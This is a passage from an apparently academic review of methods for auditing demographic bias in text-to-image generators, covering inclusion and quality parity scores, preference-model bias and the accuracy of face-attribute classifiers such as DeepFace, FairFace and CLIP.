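If all 15 images in a set show men, every female persona has a gender score of 0, so her result is 0 whatever the men's ages. The male personas average 0.83 if every man in the images is 30, and 0.92 if each draw of five has ages spread evenly from 25 to 40. Since half of the personas are female, the persona score is half of these averages, or 0.42 and 0.46, and it cannot exceed 0.50.

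The published results fit this calculation. According to Yamani and Baslyman, the Middle Eastern images failed to include women in every occupation except cashier. With human-corrected labels, the persona score was 0.46 for bakers, lawyers and software developers, 0.47 for doctors, and 0.62 for secretaries, which is about what one woman among 15 images would give.

The geometric mean therefore does its job. With an ordinary mean, the all-male set would have scored about 0.67, because female personas would have received credit for men of the right age. But the framework then averages the persona score with relevance:

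Inclusion score = (persona score + relevance) / 2

If every image clearly shows the occupation, relevance is 1 and the all-male set, with a persona score of 0.46, gets (0.46 + 1) / 2, or 0.73. This is above the threshold of 0.55, which Yamani and Baslyman call lenient. The set would pass with any relevance above 0.64.

A set of images with perfect relevance is almost impossible to fail on inclusion. If the people shown are aged 15 to 65, the worst possible set has one gender and one extreme age, such as 15 images of 65-year-old men. Its persona score is 0.33, but its inclusion score is still 0.67.

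Multiplying by relevance, as Mitchell and colleagues do, gives different results. The table compares the two methods for three invented sets.

| Set | Persona score | Relevance | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only men, occupation always clear | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Men and women, occupation often clear | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Men and women, occupation rarely clear | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

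All three sets pass when the auditor averages and fail when the auditor multiplies. This is partly because the product of two numbers below 1 is always lower than their average, so an auditor who multiplied would need a lower threshold. But the ranking also changes, with the all-male set first under averaging and second under multiplication.

The table does not show that the two methods combine relevance and resemblance at different stages. Mitchell and colleagues multiply them within each image, so the person who resembles the user must also be the one doing the job. Yamani and Baslyman average relevance over the whole set before combining it with the persona score. If 14 men appear in consulting rooms and the only woman appears against a blank wall in ordinary clothes, their method still credits female personas for her, while the men keep the average relevance high. This resembles the "construction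 worker" example, where only the men appeared on realistic building sites.

The framework also has no negative scores. A gender score is 0 or 1, and an age score lies between 0 and 1, so an image that a user would find insulting gets the maximum score if the age and gender are right. The geometric mean would not work with negative scores. If the most offensive image scored −1 on both attributes, the square root of their product would be 1, the same as for a perfect match. Mitchell and colleagues propose both the −1 to 1 scale and the geometric mean without addressing this conflict.

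Yamani and Baslyman noticed stereotypes that their score could not measure. They remark that most of the Middle Eastern faces looked alike. They also tried to remove a bindi from an Indian woman and a hijab from a Middle Eastern woman using semantic guidance, which steers the image away from a named feature. These attempts distorted the picture, added wrinkles and grey hair, or changed the person's race or gender, even though the prompt specified both.

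### Measuring relevance

For the human measure of relevance, one annotator from the Middle East gave each image one of three scores:

- 0 if nothing in it related to the occupation
- 0.5 if only the clothing did
- 1 if the clothing and at least one object did

This rubric works better for some jobs than others. A baker's apron and loaves are easy to recognise, but a lawyer may wear an ordinary suit, and a close-up of a face leaves little room for objects. Images of cashiers, bakers and doctors scored above average for every race. Images of Black, Middle Eastern and Indian people were the most likely to be irrelevant.

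The automated measure has three stages. First, the captioning model GIT describes the image. Yamani and Baslyman chose it over two alternatives because its descriptions were the most detailed. Next, software replaces "man" or "woman" in the caption with "person", so that gender does not influence the result. Finally, a zero-shot classifier, which can sort text into categories it was not trained on, estimates how well the caption fits each of the six occupations. For each one, it tests whether a statement naming the occupation follows from the caption. The image scores 1 if the classifier's confidence in the right occupation is above 0.3, 0 if it is below 0.2, and 0.5 otherwise. A small rise in confidence, from 0.19 to 0.31, therefore moves an image from irrelevant to fully relevant.

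Replacing two words left other signs of gender in GIT's captions, such as beards and red lipstick, and the classifier used these to predict the job. It was less likely to classify a bearded person as a secretary and more likely to classify one as a software developer. This works against the purpose of the score, because a male persona needs an image like the bearded secretary, and the classifier gives it a lower relevance score for departing from the stereotype. Yamani and Baslyman recommend neutralising the whole caption before classifying it.

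The captions also leave out relevant details. GIT's caption for one baker included a row of doughnuts, but its caption for another described a man in a chef's apron in a kitchen and omitted the blurred loaves, so the classifier had no sign of baking. Overall, the automated measure correlated with the human one at 0.70, but it narrowed the differences between occupations and almost removed those between races. An auditor who used only the automated measure would have missed most of the relevance gap for Black people.

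### Results for Stable Diffusion 2.1

With human-corrected labels, Indian and Middle Eastern people had the lowest persona scores, averaging 0.54 and 0.55 across the six occupations. Software developer was the lowest-scoring occupation, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew no women software developers of any race. Scores for Middle Eastern people varied widely by occupation, with cashiers at 0.83 and four of the other five occupations under 0.50. With uncorrected labels, Black and white people scored lowest instead, at 0.57 and 0.59.

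After the scores were averaged with relevance, only those for Asian, white and Latino people passed the 0.55 threshold. The scores for Black, Indian and Middle Eastern people failed, and Yamani and Baslyman report that Indian people were furthest outside the parity tolerance.

The relevance rubric explains much of these failures. The Middle Eastern persona score was 0.55, so an inclusion score of 0.55 or less implies a relevance score of 0.55 or less. A set would get about that relevance score if every image showed the right clothing but no relevant object. If the same people had appeared with stethoscopes, tills and law books, the inclusion score would have been about 0.77, and the sets would have passed without including any more women. Real viewers were harsher than the personas. Middle Eastern survey respondents, most of them women, gave the lawyers 0.12, while the personas gave them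 0.46.

### What age and gender leave out

Images of Middle Eastern men could vary widely in age and still seem to show the same man. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) found that Stable Diffusion XL drew nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional clothing. These images would match a male persona, but a clean-shaven man in a suit might not find anyone like himself in them.

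Researchers usually measure this kind of sameness by converting each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the embeddings by cosine similarity. The similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower when the images have less in common. Mucher and colleagues calculate a homogeneity gap, the average similarity between images within a group minus their average similarity to images of other groups. They found that images classified as Black were more alike than those of other races in all three systems they tested. In Flux Schnell, the gap for Black faces was 0.110.

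Images can be alike in their faces or in the rest of the picture. For images classified as Asian, Mucher and colleagues found larger gaps when they compared whole images than when they compared only faces (0.106 against 0.083 in Imagen 4 Fast). This suggests that the style and composition varied less than the people did. When they grouped images by skin tone, the darkest faces in Imagen 4 Fast had an average similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for the next darkest group. But the system had produced only 40 faces that dark. The face-recognition software may also be worse at telling dark-skinned people apart, which would raise the similarity score. Running it on real photographs of the same groups would help show whether the high similarity comes from the software or from the generated faces.

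**Clothing and nationality.** A more direct test is whether people's clothes change with what they are doing. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) used Stable Diffusion to generate people from 16 countries doing activities such as cooking, hiking, working and playing sports, with 25 images per prompt. It compared each image with pictures of "a person" from the same country. For the United States, Britain and Australia, the average similarity was 0.40, because people wore aprons to cook and polo shirts to play golf. For 13 countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania it was 0.74, and for Papua New Guinea it was 0.88. Papua New Guineans were shown shirtless and in face paint whether they were cooking or on a flight. Indigenous Americans were shown in feathered headgear even when the prompt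 asked for caps.

Newer systems also often show people from some regions in traditional clothing. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) used DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview to draw people from 206 countries in five everyday activities, with one image per system for each combination. Manual labelling found traditional clothing in 28.4% of all images, but in 70.4% of those for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% of those for South Asia. Of the football and jogging images, 15.9% showed someone taking part in clothes unsuited to sport. This rate was higher for Gemini, the newer system, than for DALL-E 3 (18.2% against 13.6%).

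Many people wear traditional clothing every day, so showing it is not a mistake in itself, but users who do not wear it may find nobody like themselves in the images. Some of the traditional clothing comes from an automatic step that expands the user's prompt before DALL-E 3 draws anything. The expanded prompt contained the word "traditional" for 50.3% of images with traditional clothing, compared with 16.6% of the rest.

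Alsudais also found that when three models rated each image's relevance to its prompt, they gave higher ratings to images with traditional clothing if the prompt named the country. Without the country name, this preference weakened or reversed. An audit that measured relevance this way would reward the stereotype, and the higher relevance would raise the inclusion score. Yamani and Baslyman's pipeline avoids this error because its classifier covers only occupations.

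In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images* (2025), rewriting prompts for three image generators reduced an index of stereotyping by about 61% on average, but a user study showed that it could also make images less relevant to the request. If an inclusion score averages stereotyping and relevance, a gain in one can hide a loss in the other, so an audit should report them separately.

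Scoring with personas defined by age and gender would reveal some of the bias in images of disabled people. Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, generated 119,680 images with 17 systems, using prompts that named a disability and matching prompts that did not. Older white women appeared almost 20 times as often in images of "mobility impaired" people as in images with no disability in the prompt, while young white women appeared about a fifth as often. Young female personas would therefore score poorly on such a set.

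The same personas would not reveal that almost everyone was shown in a wheelchair. Lichtenberg and colleagues found that wheelchairs dominated in every system, for both "mobility impaired" and "disabled". *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared images of "a person with a disability" with images of blind people, deaf people and people with mobility impairments. In both Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3, the general images were most similar to those of people with mobility impairments. A deaf user who asks for "a person with a disability" is therefore unlikely to find a match, whatever their age and gender.

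Lichtenberg and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of visually distinct images in a set. It uses the same entropy calculation as the effective number of groups, but applies it to similarities between images instead of shares of categories. Prompts for disabled and mobility-impaired people produced the least variety. The images for these prompts also got the highest automated scores for matching the text, probably because a wheelchair is the easiest sign of disability to recognise. As with clothing, the most stereotyped images scored highest. No disabled people took part in the labelling, so the study doesn't show which images disabled viewers would accept.

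### Adding attributes, or asking the people shown

One remedy is to give the personas more attributes, which the framework allows. If half of the female personas wore a headscarf and half did not, a set in which every woman wore one would score 0 for the female personas without one. But the auditor would have to decide which attributes matter and how common each should be. An even split for headscarves would be arbitrary in most countries.

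*GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of attributes. Language models write multiple-choice questions about an object, such as what a house's walls are made of, and a vision-language model answers them for every image. The score is the effective number of answers, rescaled so that 0 means the same answer every time and 1 means that all answers are equally common. In 160,000 images of objects from 16 countries, 99% of the Egyptian houses generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 were made of stone, and 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria showed dirt or gravel roads. The vision-language model agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 86% of 240 test questions about objects and backgrounds.

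Basu and colleagues did not study people, but similar questions could cover hairstyles, clothing or mobility aids. The answers would show an auditor where images of a group lack variety. The auditor would still not know whether members of that group mind, since they do not always want more variety.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) starts from how communities want to be shown. The researchers worked with three organisations, representing blind and partially sighted people in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and little people in the United States. Each had already assembled a library of 400 photographs showing how its members wished to appear. The Kenyan blindness organisation wanted images to show braille displays correctly, and also to include blind students and blind people with careers, to counter the belief that educating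 blind children is pointless.

The researchers turned captions from each library into prompts and generated 300 images per community with three systems. They asked a representative of the community to rate each image from 1 to 5, then trained a vision-language model to predict the ratings. On images kept out of training, the model's predictions agreed with the representatives' ratings significantly better than did standard measures of how well an image matches its prompt. The model was unreliable for one community, which supplied fewer ratings.

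This comes closer than personas to the original idea of inclusion, because a low rating can mark an image as stereotyped even when the person in it has the right age, gender and disability. But unlike personas, it needs a separate model for each community, and each model learns from one person's ratings. Although the representatives had consulted their members at length, a member who disagreed with the consensus would have no separate score. The researchers also removed images of deformed bodies before the rating, to spare the representatives, so the models may not give such images low scores.

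## Quality: whether every group is drawn equally well

A text-to-image system could draw equal numbers of Black, Indian and white doctors, with men and women of all ages in each group, and still give the Indian doctors misaligned eyes or fused fingers. These flaws could leave both the diversity and inclusion scores unchanged. Personas cover only age and gender, and relevance covers only clothing and objects, so an image with a deformed face can get full marks on both. The diversity score may even hide the problem, because reviewers discard faces that are too poorly drawn to assign to a race.

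### The parity test

For Yamani and Baslyman, quality means photorealism, although an auditor may choose another property. Their test limits how far any group's score may be from the average. For every group a:

|q(a) − q̄| ≤ ε

Here q(a) is the average quality score for images of group a, q̄ is the average of these scores over all groups, and ε is the parity tolerance. Stable Diffusion 2.1 passed with a tolerance of 0.15. Its images of Middle Eastern people scored below average in quality, but within the tolerance.

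The test is relative, so a system that deforms every group's faces equally badly also passes. It is also slightly lenient because the average includes the group under test. If five groups have the same score and the sixth scores d lower, the sixth is only 5d/6 below the average. With a tolerance of 0.15, it could therefore score 0.18 lower than the others and still pass. Converting ratings from a 1–3 scale to a 0–1 scale makes the test more lenient still, because the same tolerance then allows gaps of 0.30 on the original scale.

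Averages can also hide the worst images. On a 1–3 scale, a group whose images all have minor flaws averages 2, and so does a group with half its images perfect and half unusable. Publishing the share of images at each rating would distinguish the two.

### An annotator, a survey and a classifier

Yamani and Baslyman tried three ways of scoring quality. First, one annotator from the Middle East rated each image 1 if it was extremely deformed, 2 if it was photorealistic with some deformation, and 3 if it was photorealistic. Second, survey respondents, most of them Middle Eastern, looked at sets of five images of people of their own race and counted how many they would use in a project.

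For Middle Eastern images, the annotator and the respondents ranked the six occupations similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.76 (1 means identical rankings). But with only six occupations, the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The annotator's averages are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each covers only five images. They range from 2.2 to 2.6, so changing one image's rating by one point would shift an occupation's average by half that range.

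The two methods disagreed more about the differences between races. The table converts both scales to run from 0 to 1.

| Group shown | Annotator (1–3) | Respondents (usable images of 5) | Annotator, converted | Respondents, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.73 | 2.60 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| South Asian | 2.48 | 1.27 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Middle Eastern | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

The annotator rated South Asian images slightly above Middle Eastern ones, but the respondents found only half as many South Asian images usable as Middle Eastern ones. If these were the only three groups, the system would pass the parity test on the annotator's converted scores and narrowly fail on the respondents' scores. But only three South Asian people answered the survey. If one of them had accepted one more image per set, the system would have passed on the respondents' scores too.

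The two methods also measured different things. A respondent might reject a realistic portrait because it looks stereotyped or does not show the job, so the low South Asian figure does not necessarily mean the faces were deformed. Yamani and Baslyman recommend having at least one annotator from each group shown.

For the third method, which was automated, Yamani and Baslyman fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, to predict the annotator's three ratings. They give the size of the training set as 1,350 images in one place and about 3,000 in another. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The macro F1, which counts all three ratings equally, was 0.49 during development and 0.39 on the 1,110 study images. Random guessing would get about 0.33 if the three ratings were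 equally common.

A version of F1 that gives more weight to common ratings stayed at about 0.50, so the classifier did worst on the rarer ratings. The annotator's averages imply that extremely deformed images, the most important ones for an audit to find, were fairly rare. The classifier would also need newly labelled training images for a new version of the image generator, because the generator's faults would differ and people's standards would have risen.

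Two ready-made substitutes failed because they were built for other tasks. The object detector YOLOv8 gives a confidence score for whether an image contains a person, and the score stayed high even for deformed faces. A good detector should recognise people even under poor conditions, so its score is a poor measure of deformity. Software for detecting AI-generated images checks how an image was made, so it labelled almost every face as AI-generated, and its confidence did not correlate with quality.

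### Comparing images with reference photographs

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real photographs. The Inception network converts each image into an embedding of 2,048 numbers, called features. FID uses the mean (μ) and covariance matrix (Σ) of the features in each set. The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

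FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term measures the distance between the means. The second measures the difference in spread, where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better, and identical distributions score 0.

FID rewards a system for resembling the reference set in every way, including who appears in it. Suppose FID used only one feature, equal to 1 for white faces and 0 for Black faces. It would then be the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If 80% of the reference photographs showed white people, a system that drew 80% white people would score a perfect 0. One that drew equal numbers would score 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10, even if every face were flawless.

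To compare groups fairly, an auditor would need separate reference photographs for each group, with similar poses, lighting and backgrounds. The auditor would also need thousands of generated images per group. Yamani and Baslyman had 90 per race, far too few to estimate the covariances of 2,048 features.

The features may also suit some images better than others. Inception learned from ImageNet, a collection dominated by North American and Western European scenes. In *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) collected over 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia on images of six kinds of object, such as cars and cooking pots. In all three regions, when annotators chose which of two images looked more like a third, features from the newer networks CLIP and DINOv2 predicted their choices significantly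 better than Inception's did.

### Matching images to prompts

CLIP learned from images and their captions to give matching pairs similar embeddings. CLIPScore measures how well a generated image fits its prompt by calculating the cosine similarity between their CLIP embeddings. It doesn't really measure realism, since an image of a doctor with a misshapen hand may still closely match the prompt "a doctor".

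The score depends on how captions in the training data describe each group. If photographs captioned with a country's name mostly show traditional scenes, an ordinary modern scene will match that name less well. In Hall and colleagues' tests, generated images of Africa and Southeast Asia, which were often stereotyped, scored 2 to 5 points higher for similarity to the region's name than generated images of Europe or real photographs. CLIPScore was much more reliable for checking whether a requested object was present, wherever the annotators lived. It may therefore help to show that a system has drawn a stethoscope, but a higher score for one group's images does not mean they are better drawn.

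### Learning what people prefer

Preference models learn to predict which of several images people will choose. In a common method, the model gives each image a score s, and training adjusts the scores to fit recorded human choices using this rule:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(s_A) / [exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)]

If image A scores one point higher than image B, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. This rule does not separate realism from taste, so the scores reflect whatever influenced the original choices.

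*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training data for three widely used models was collected. For PickScore, anonymous users of a web app wrote prompts and picked the images they preferred. For ImageReward, annotators rated each image's fidelity, harmlessness and match to the prompt, then ranked the images overall. For HPS, annotators ranked images by quality and match to the prompt, giving priority to quality.

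The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a simpler model that rates an image's aesthetics from its CLIP features and ignores the prompt. Developers of early versions of Stable Diffusion used it to select training images. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, found that the ratings it learned from came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. They also found, in about 1.2 billion images it had scored, that a commonly used cutoff was more likely to keep images whose captions mentioned women and to remove those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. This does not prove that the predictor responds to gender itself because, for example, captions of professional portraits may mention women more often.

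### How closely automated scores follow human ratings

*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) compared automated and human scores for 26 systems using its benchmark, HEIM. At least five crowdworkers rated each image.

| Property | Automated measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | CLIPScore | 0.42 |
| Photorealism | FID | 0.59 |
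| Aesthetics | LAION-Aesthetics | 0.39 |

Even the best of these correlations explains only about a third of the variation in human ratings. The systems are now outdated, and none averaged above 3 out of 5 for photorealism, compared with 4.48 for real photographs. But poor images don't fully explain the LAION predictor's weakness, because its rank correlation with people's ratings was also low, at 0.29, on a human-annotated benchmark in the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026).

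HEIM also compared one aspect of quality between groups. Lee and colleagues changed the gender words in prompts or rewrote the prompts in African American dialect, then checked how well the images matched the prompts. About half the systems got lower human ratings after these changes. Openjourney's rating fell by 0.25 points on a five-point scale when the prompts were in dialect. This test can show that a system serves some users worse, which comparing the faces in the images would miss.

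Human ratings also depend on who gives them. Hall and colleagues found that annotators from different regions agreed less about which image was more appealing than about which was more similar to a reference. They agreed least about the appeal of images of Europe. Some preferred realistic objects, others bright colours, luxury or exaggerated backgrounds. Hall and colleagues therefore recommend telling annotators whether to follow a fixed definition or their own taste, and avoiding majority votes that hide disagreement. For a parity test, a narrow question about visible deformities should get more consistent answers across regions than a question about appeal.

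### Whether preference models score groups evenly

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether preference models score images of different groups differently. Abdel Magid and colleagues used matched sets of generated images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of white people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt contained a negative word such as "dishonest".

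The models also tended to score men and women higher in jobs where their own gender is the majority in US employment statistics. This would distort an audit like Yamani and Baslyman's, because a well-drawn woman could get a lower "quality" score as a software developer than as a secretary.

Abdel Magid and colleagues then repeatedly adjusted images to increase their scores, using prompts that did not mention race. Among images that initially showed people who were not white, an average of 89% showed white people after optimisation with HPS, and 76% did after optimisation with ImageReward. Optimising for PickScore increased the rate of sexualised images by 19% for women and 7% for men. Preference models can therefore give higher scores for changes unrelated to how well a person is drawn.

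Matched images still differ in small ways, such as earrings or backgrounds, and the generator may have drawn some groups worse, in which case an accurate quality score should differ between groups. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) partly avoid this problem by giving the same images to several scorers. They used FLUX to generate images of men and women of seven ethnicities doing 42 everyday activities. HPSv2.0 scored the men 0.60 standard deviations higher on average, while its successor HPSv2.1 and PickScore scored the women higher, by 0.10 and 0.12. Since all three scored the same images, their scores cannot all be fair measures of quality.

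The results for race are less consistent. In Cai and colleagues' test, HPSv2.0 scored images of white people slightly below the average for all groups, but in Abdel Magid and colleagues' test, HPS ranked them highest. A ranking of racial groups from one set of images may not hold for another.

**Skin tone.** Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, isolated skin tone by lightening or darkening the skin in 54 generated images and 210 real photographs while leaving the other pixels almost unchanged. The table shows how far the skin tone shifted when the scorer picked the best of four versions, compared with a random choice. A shift of 26 degrees is about one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale.

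| Scorer | Generated faces | Real faces |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | 26.1° darker | No significant shift |
| HPSv2 | 14.3° darker | 4.3° lighter |
| PickScore | 5.2° darker | 3.2° darker |
| ImageReward | No significant shift | No significant shift |

Someone auditing only generated faces would have concluded that LAION-Aesthetics strongly favours dark skin. On real photographs, LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore mostly gave lower scores to any edited version, whether lighter or darker. This is good evidence that generated test images can create a false impression of bias. It does not refute the findings on race, as Xu acknowledges, because changing the lightness of someone's skin leaves their hair and facial features the same. Even on real faces, HPSv2 and PickScore showed small shifts in opposite directions.

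**Attractiveness.** Some of the uneven scoring may come from a preference for attractive faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank faces. Participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Even among the real photographs, they ranked faces they found more attractive higher. The effect was weaker but persisted when the instructions asked about "image fidelity/quality" instead of "aesthetic preference".

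Mannering and colleagues used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard. Attractive generated faces beat less attractive real ones by 124 Elo points, enough to win about two comparisons out of three. Attractive real faces beat less attractive generated ones by only 12 points.

The researchers also edited 40 facial attributes one at a time. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the scores of four of the five preference models, from 0.49 for MPS to 0.68 for HPSv2.1. ImageReward's scores had a correlation of 0.30 with attractiveness. PickScore also gave higher scores to younger faces, and HPSv2.1 gave lower scores to fatter ones. The correlation with attractiveness was weaker on real photographs, at 0.35 for HPSv3, but editing faults cannot explain it because those photographs were not edited. If a system draws one group older than another, a gap in their preference scores could reflect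 age rather than image quality.

Mannering and colleagues removed part of this effect by predicting the attractiveness of each face and adjusting the preference score to offset it. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09. But the attractiveness predictions come from a second model, trained on labelled photographs of celebrities, which may itself judge beauty differently between groups.

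Preference models create a further problem when developers have used them to train the system under audit, because the system may have learned to produce whatever the model gives high scores. After Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned two generators in this way, the faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. The same preference model would score that shift as an improvement in quality.

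### Asking a model about the image

Question-answering scores come from vision-language models. VQAScore, for example, is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. An auditor could instead ask such a model about specific faults, such as misaligned eyes or hands without five fingers. This is closer to what Yamani and Baslyman's annotator did than computing FID or a preference score.

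The answers can still depend on who is shown. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that VQAScore ranked white people above Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones. Such associations are less likely to affect the answer to a question about five fingers than to one about whether someone looks competent, but a judge could still have been trained on fewer examples of some groups.

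Existing benchmarks do not show whether judges spot faults equally well in images of every group. *MJ-Bench* (2024) tests multimodal judges for bias by age, gender, race and nationality, and separately tests their response to faults such as motion blur. A judge could do well on both tests and still miss faults more often on darker faces. *AesBiasBench* (2025) tests whether gender, age or education biases models' aesthetic ratings, but these ratings concern taste more than visible faults.

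Yamani and Baslyman's failure to automate quality scoring is therefore still a reason for caution, although today's judges are far more capable than a fine-tuned ResNet-50. A direct test could add the same faults, such as a displaced eye or an extra finger, to real photographs of people from each group and compare how often the judge detects them. The test would also need unaltered photographs, because a judge that wrongly reports faults in one group's faces would show a quality gap where none exists.

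## Automated annotators: how well models label generated people

Models label a generated person's apparent gender, race and age more reliably than they rate how well the person is drawn. Reported accuracies still range from almost 100% to far below chance, sometimes for the same model. Accuracy depends on the images and categories the researchers chose and on what they counted as the right answer.

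### Four ways to label one image

Suppose an auditor wants to label a single image generated from "a photo face of a doctor".

A face classifier finds the face and crops the image around it. A neural network trained on labelled photographs then gives each category a probability, for example 60% for Latino and 30% for Middle Eastern, and the most probable category becomes the label. DeepFace estimates race, gender, emotion and age in years. FairFace was trained on a dataset of the same name, which its creators balanced by race, gender and age, and it sorts people into age bands. Both choose from a fixed list of categories, so a person who fits none of them still gets a label. A face classifier also cannot tell which of several people the prompt describes. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, rejected such classifiers because they can confuse the main subject with a crowd in the background.

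CLIP, which matches images with captions, can classify generated people without any training on labelled faces. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The user writes one description per category, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", and CLIP picks the one with the highest cosine similarity to the image. Adding a category only requires another description. CLIP learned from web captions and absorbed their associations. In its text embeddings, "nurse" is unusually close to "female" and "doctor" to "male", so a white coat might make CLIP more likely to label a woman as a man.

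A captioning model writes a sentence about the image, which provides a label only if it happens to mention the attribute. Yamani and Baslyman, who used GIT for captioning, therefore kept DeepFace as a fallback for labeling gender.

The vision-language judge in *BiasIG* answers separate questions about sex, race and age. If it replies "unknown", the software clears the conversation and asks again. If the judge keeps failing, the software discards the image. Judges can follow instructions that a face classifier cannot, such as describing only the person on the left or answering "neither" when the image is ambiguous.

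### DeepFace in the 2024 audit

Yamani and Baslyman compared DeepFace's race labels with their corrected labels on all 1,110 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. DeepFace did worst on Middle Eastern, Latino and Asian faces, which it often confused with one another or labelled white.

It also used the label "white" too often. In four of the six occupations, its recall for white people (the share of them it labelled white) was higher than its precision (the share of its "white" labels that were right). This happens only when a model labels more people white than there are white people. If 50 of 100 people are white and a classifier labels 60 people white, 45 of them correctly, its recall is 90% and its precision is 75%.

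DeepFace assigned races to the 38 images that the reviewer excluded for having no usable face. It labelled 18 of them white, nearly three times as many as an even split across six races would give. It also had trouble with greyscale images.

DeepFace alone labeled gender with an average F1 score of 0.81. Using GIT's captions first, and DeepFace only when the captions didn't indicate gender, raised this to 0.94. DeepFace also underestimated ages, especially men's, and its estimates varied less than the corrected ages did, which made the people in the images seem more alike in age.

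DeepFace probably agreed with viewers less than these comparisons suggest, because people corrected its labels instead of labelling from scratch. Yamani and Baslyman acknowledge that this biases the human labels towards the model's.

### Two recent tests that seem to conflict

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön checked three classifiers before using one to evaluate their method in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (October 2026). They generated images of two to four people with FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, using prompts such as "a group of three Black women", so that everyone in an image should have the same race and gender. They kept only the images in which a detector found the right number of faces, which left 1,832 faces.

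| Classifier | Race correct | Gender correct | Race label outside the four tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 95.7% | 99.7% | 2.5% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 99.9% | 0% |
| DeepFace | 87.7% | 92.7% | 7.5% |

The four races were white, Black, Asian and Indian. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön left out Middle Eastern and Latino people because earlier work had found that classifiers often confuse them with other groups. The test therefore omits two of the three groups on which DeepFace performed worst in 2024, so 95% accuracy here is weak evidence of how accurate the labels would be in an audit that uses all six races.

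The averages could also hide lower accuracy for one race, since there is no breakdown by race. If each race made up a quarter of the faces and all of FairFace's errors fell on one of them, FairFace would be right about that race only 83% of the time. Under the same assumptions, DeepFace would be right 51% of the time.

In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (January 2026), Doh, Gulati and colleagues found much worse results for DeepFace. They generated 26,400 faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using prompts of the form "Front photo of a [attribute] [race] [gender]". The prompts covered three races, two genders and ten adjectives such as "happy" and "unhappy", plus a version with no adjective. Each model produced 200 images per combination. The researchers cropped the images to the face and counted a gender label as correct if it matched the prompt. The table shows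 DeepFace's results.

| Prompt asked for | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Unhappy women | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| Unintelligent women | 18.5% | 65.0% |
| Women, no adjective | 51.1% | 76.5% |
| Men, no adjective | 99.6% | 100% |

DeepFace was at least 98.5% accurate for men, whatever the adjective. For women generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, it was much more accurate when they were happy (68.7%) than when they were unhappy, but it still labelled almost a third of the happy women as men.

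The two studies are compatible. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön averaged over men and women. If the genders were equally common and DeepFace labelled every man correctly, an overall accuracy of 92.7% means that it labelled about 85% of the women correctly. That is not far above the 76.5% that Doh and colleagues found for women generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from prompts with no adjective. The remaining difference could easily come from the generators, since one test used larger, newer models and the other smaller or older ones.

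The October test did not examine the effect of the adjective. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, Doh and colleagues saw exaggerated frowns and downturned mouths on the "unhappy" faces. In the newer model, the unhappy women also looked older and less groomed, and wore no make-up. DeepFace may be more likely to label a face as a woman's if it is smiling, young or wearing make-up. Doh and colleagues did not vary these features separately, so their results cannot show which one matters most.

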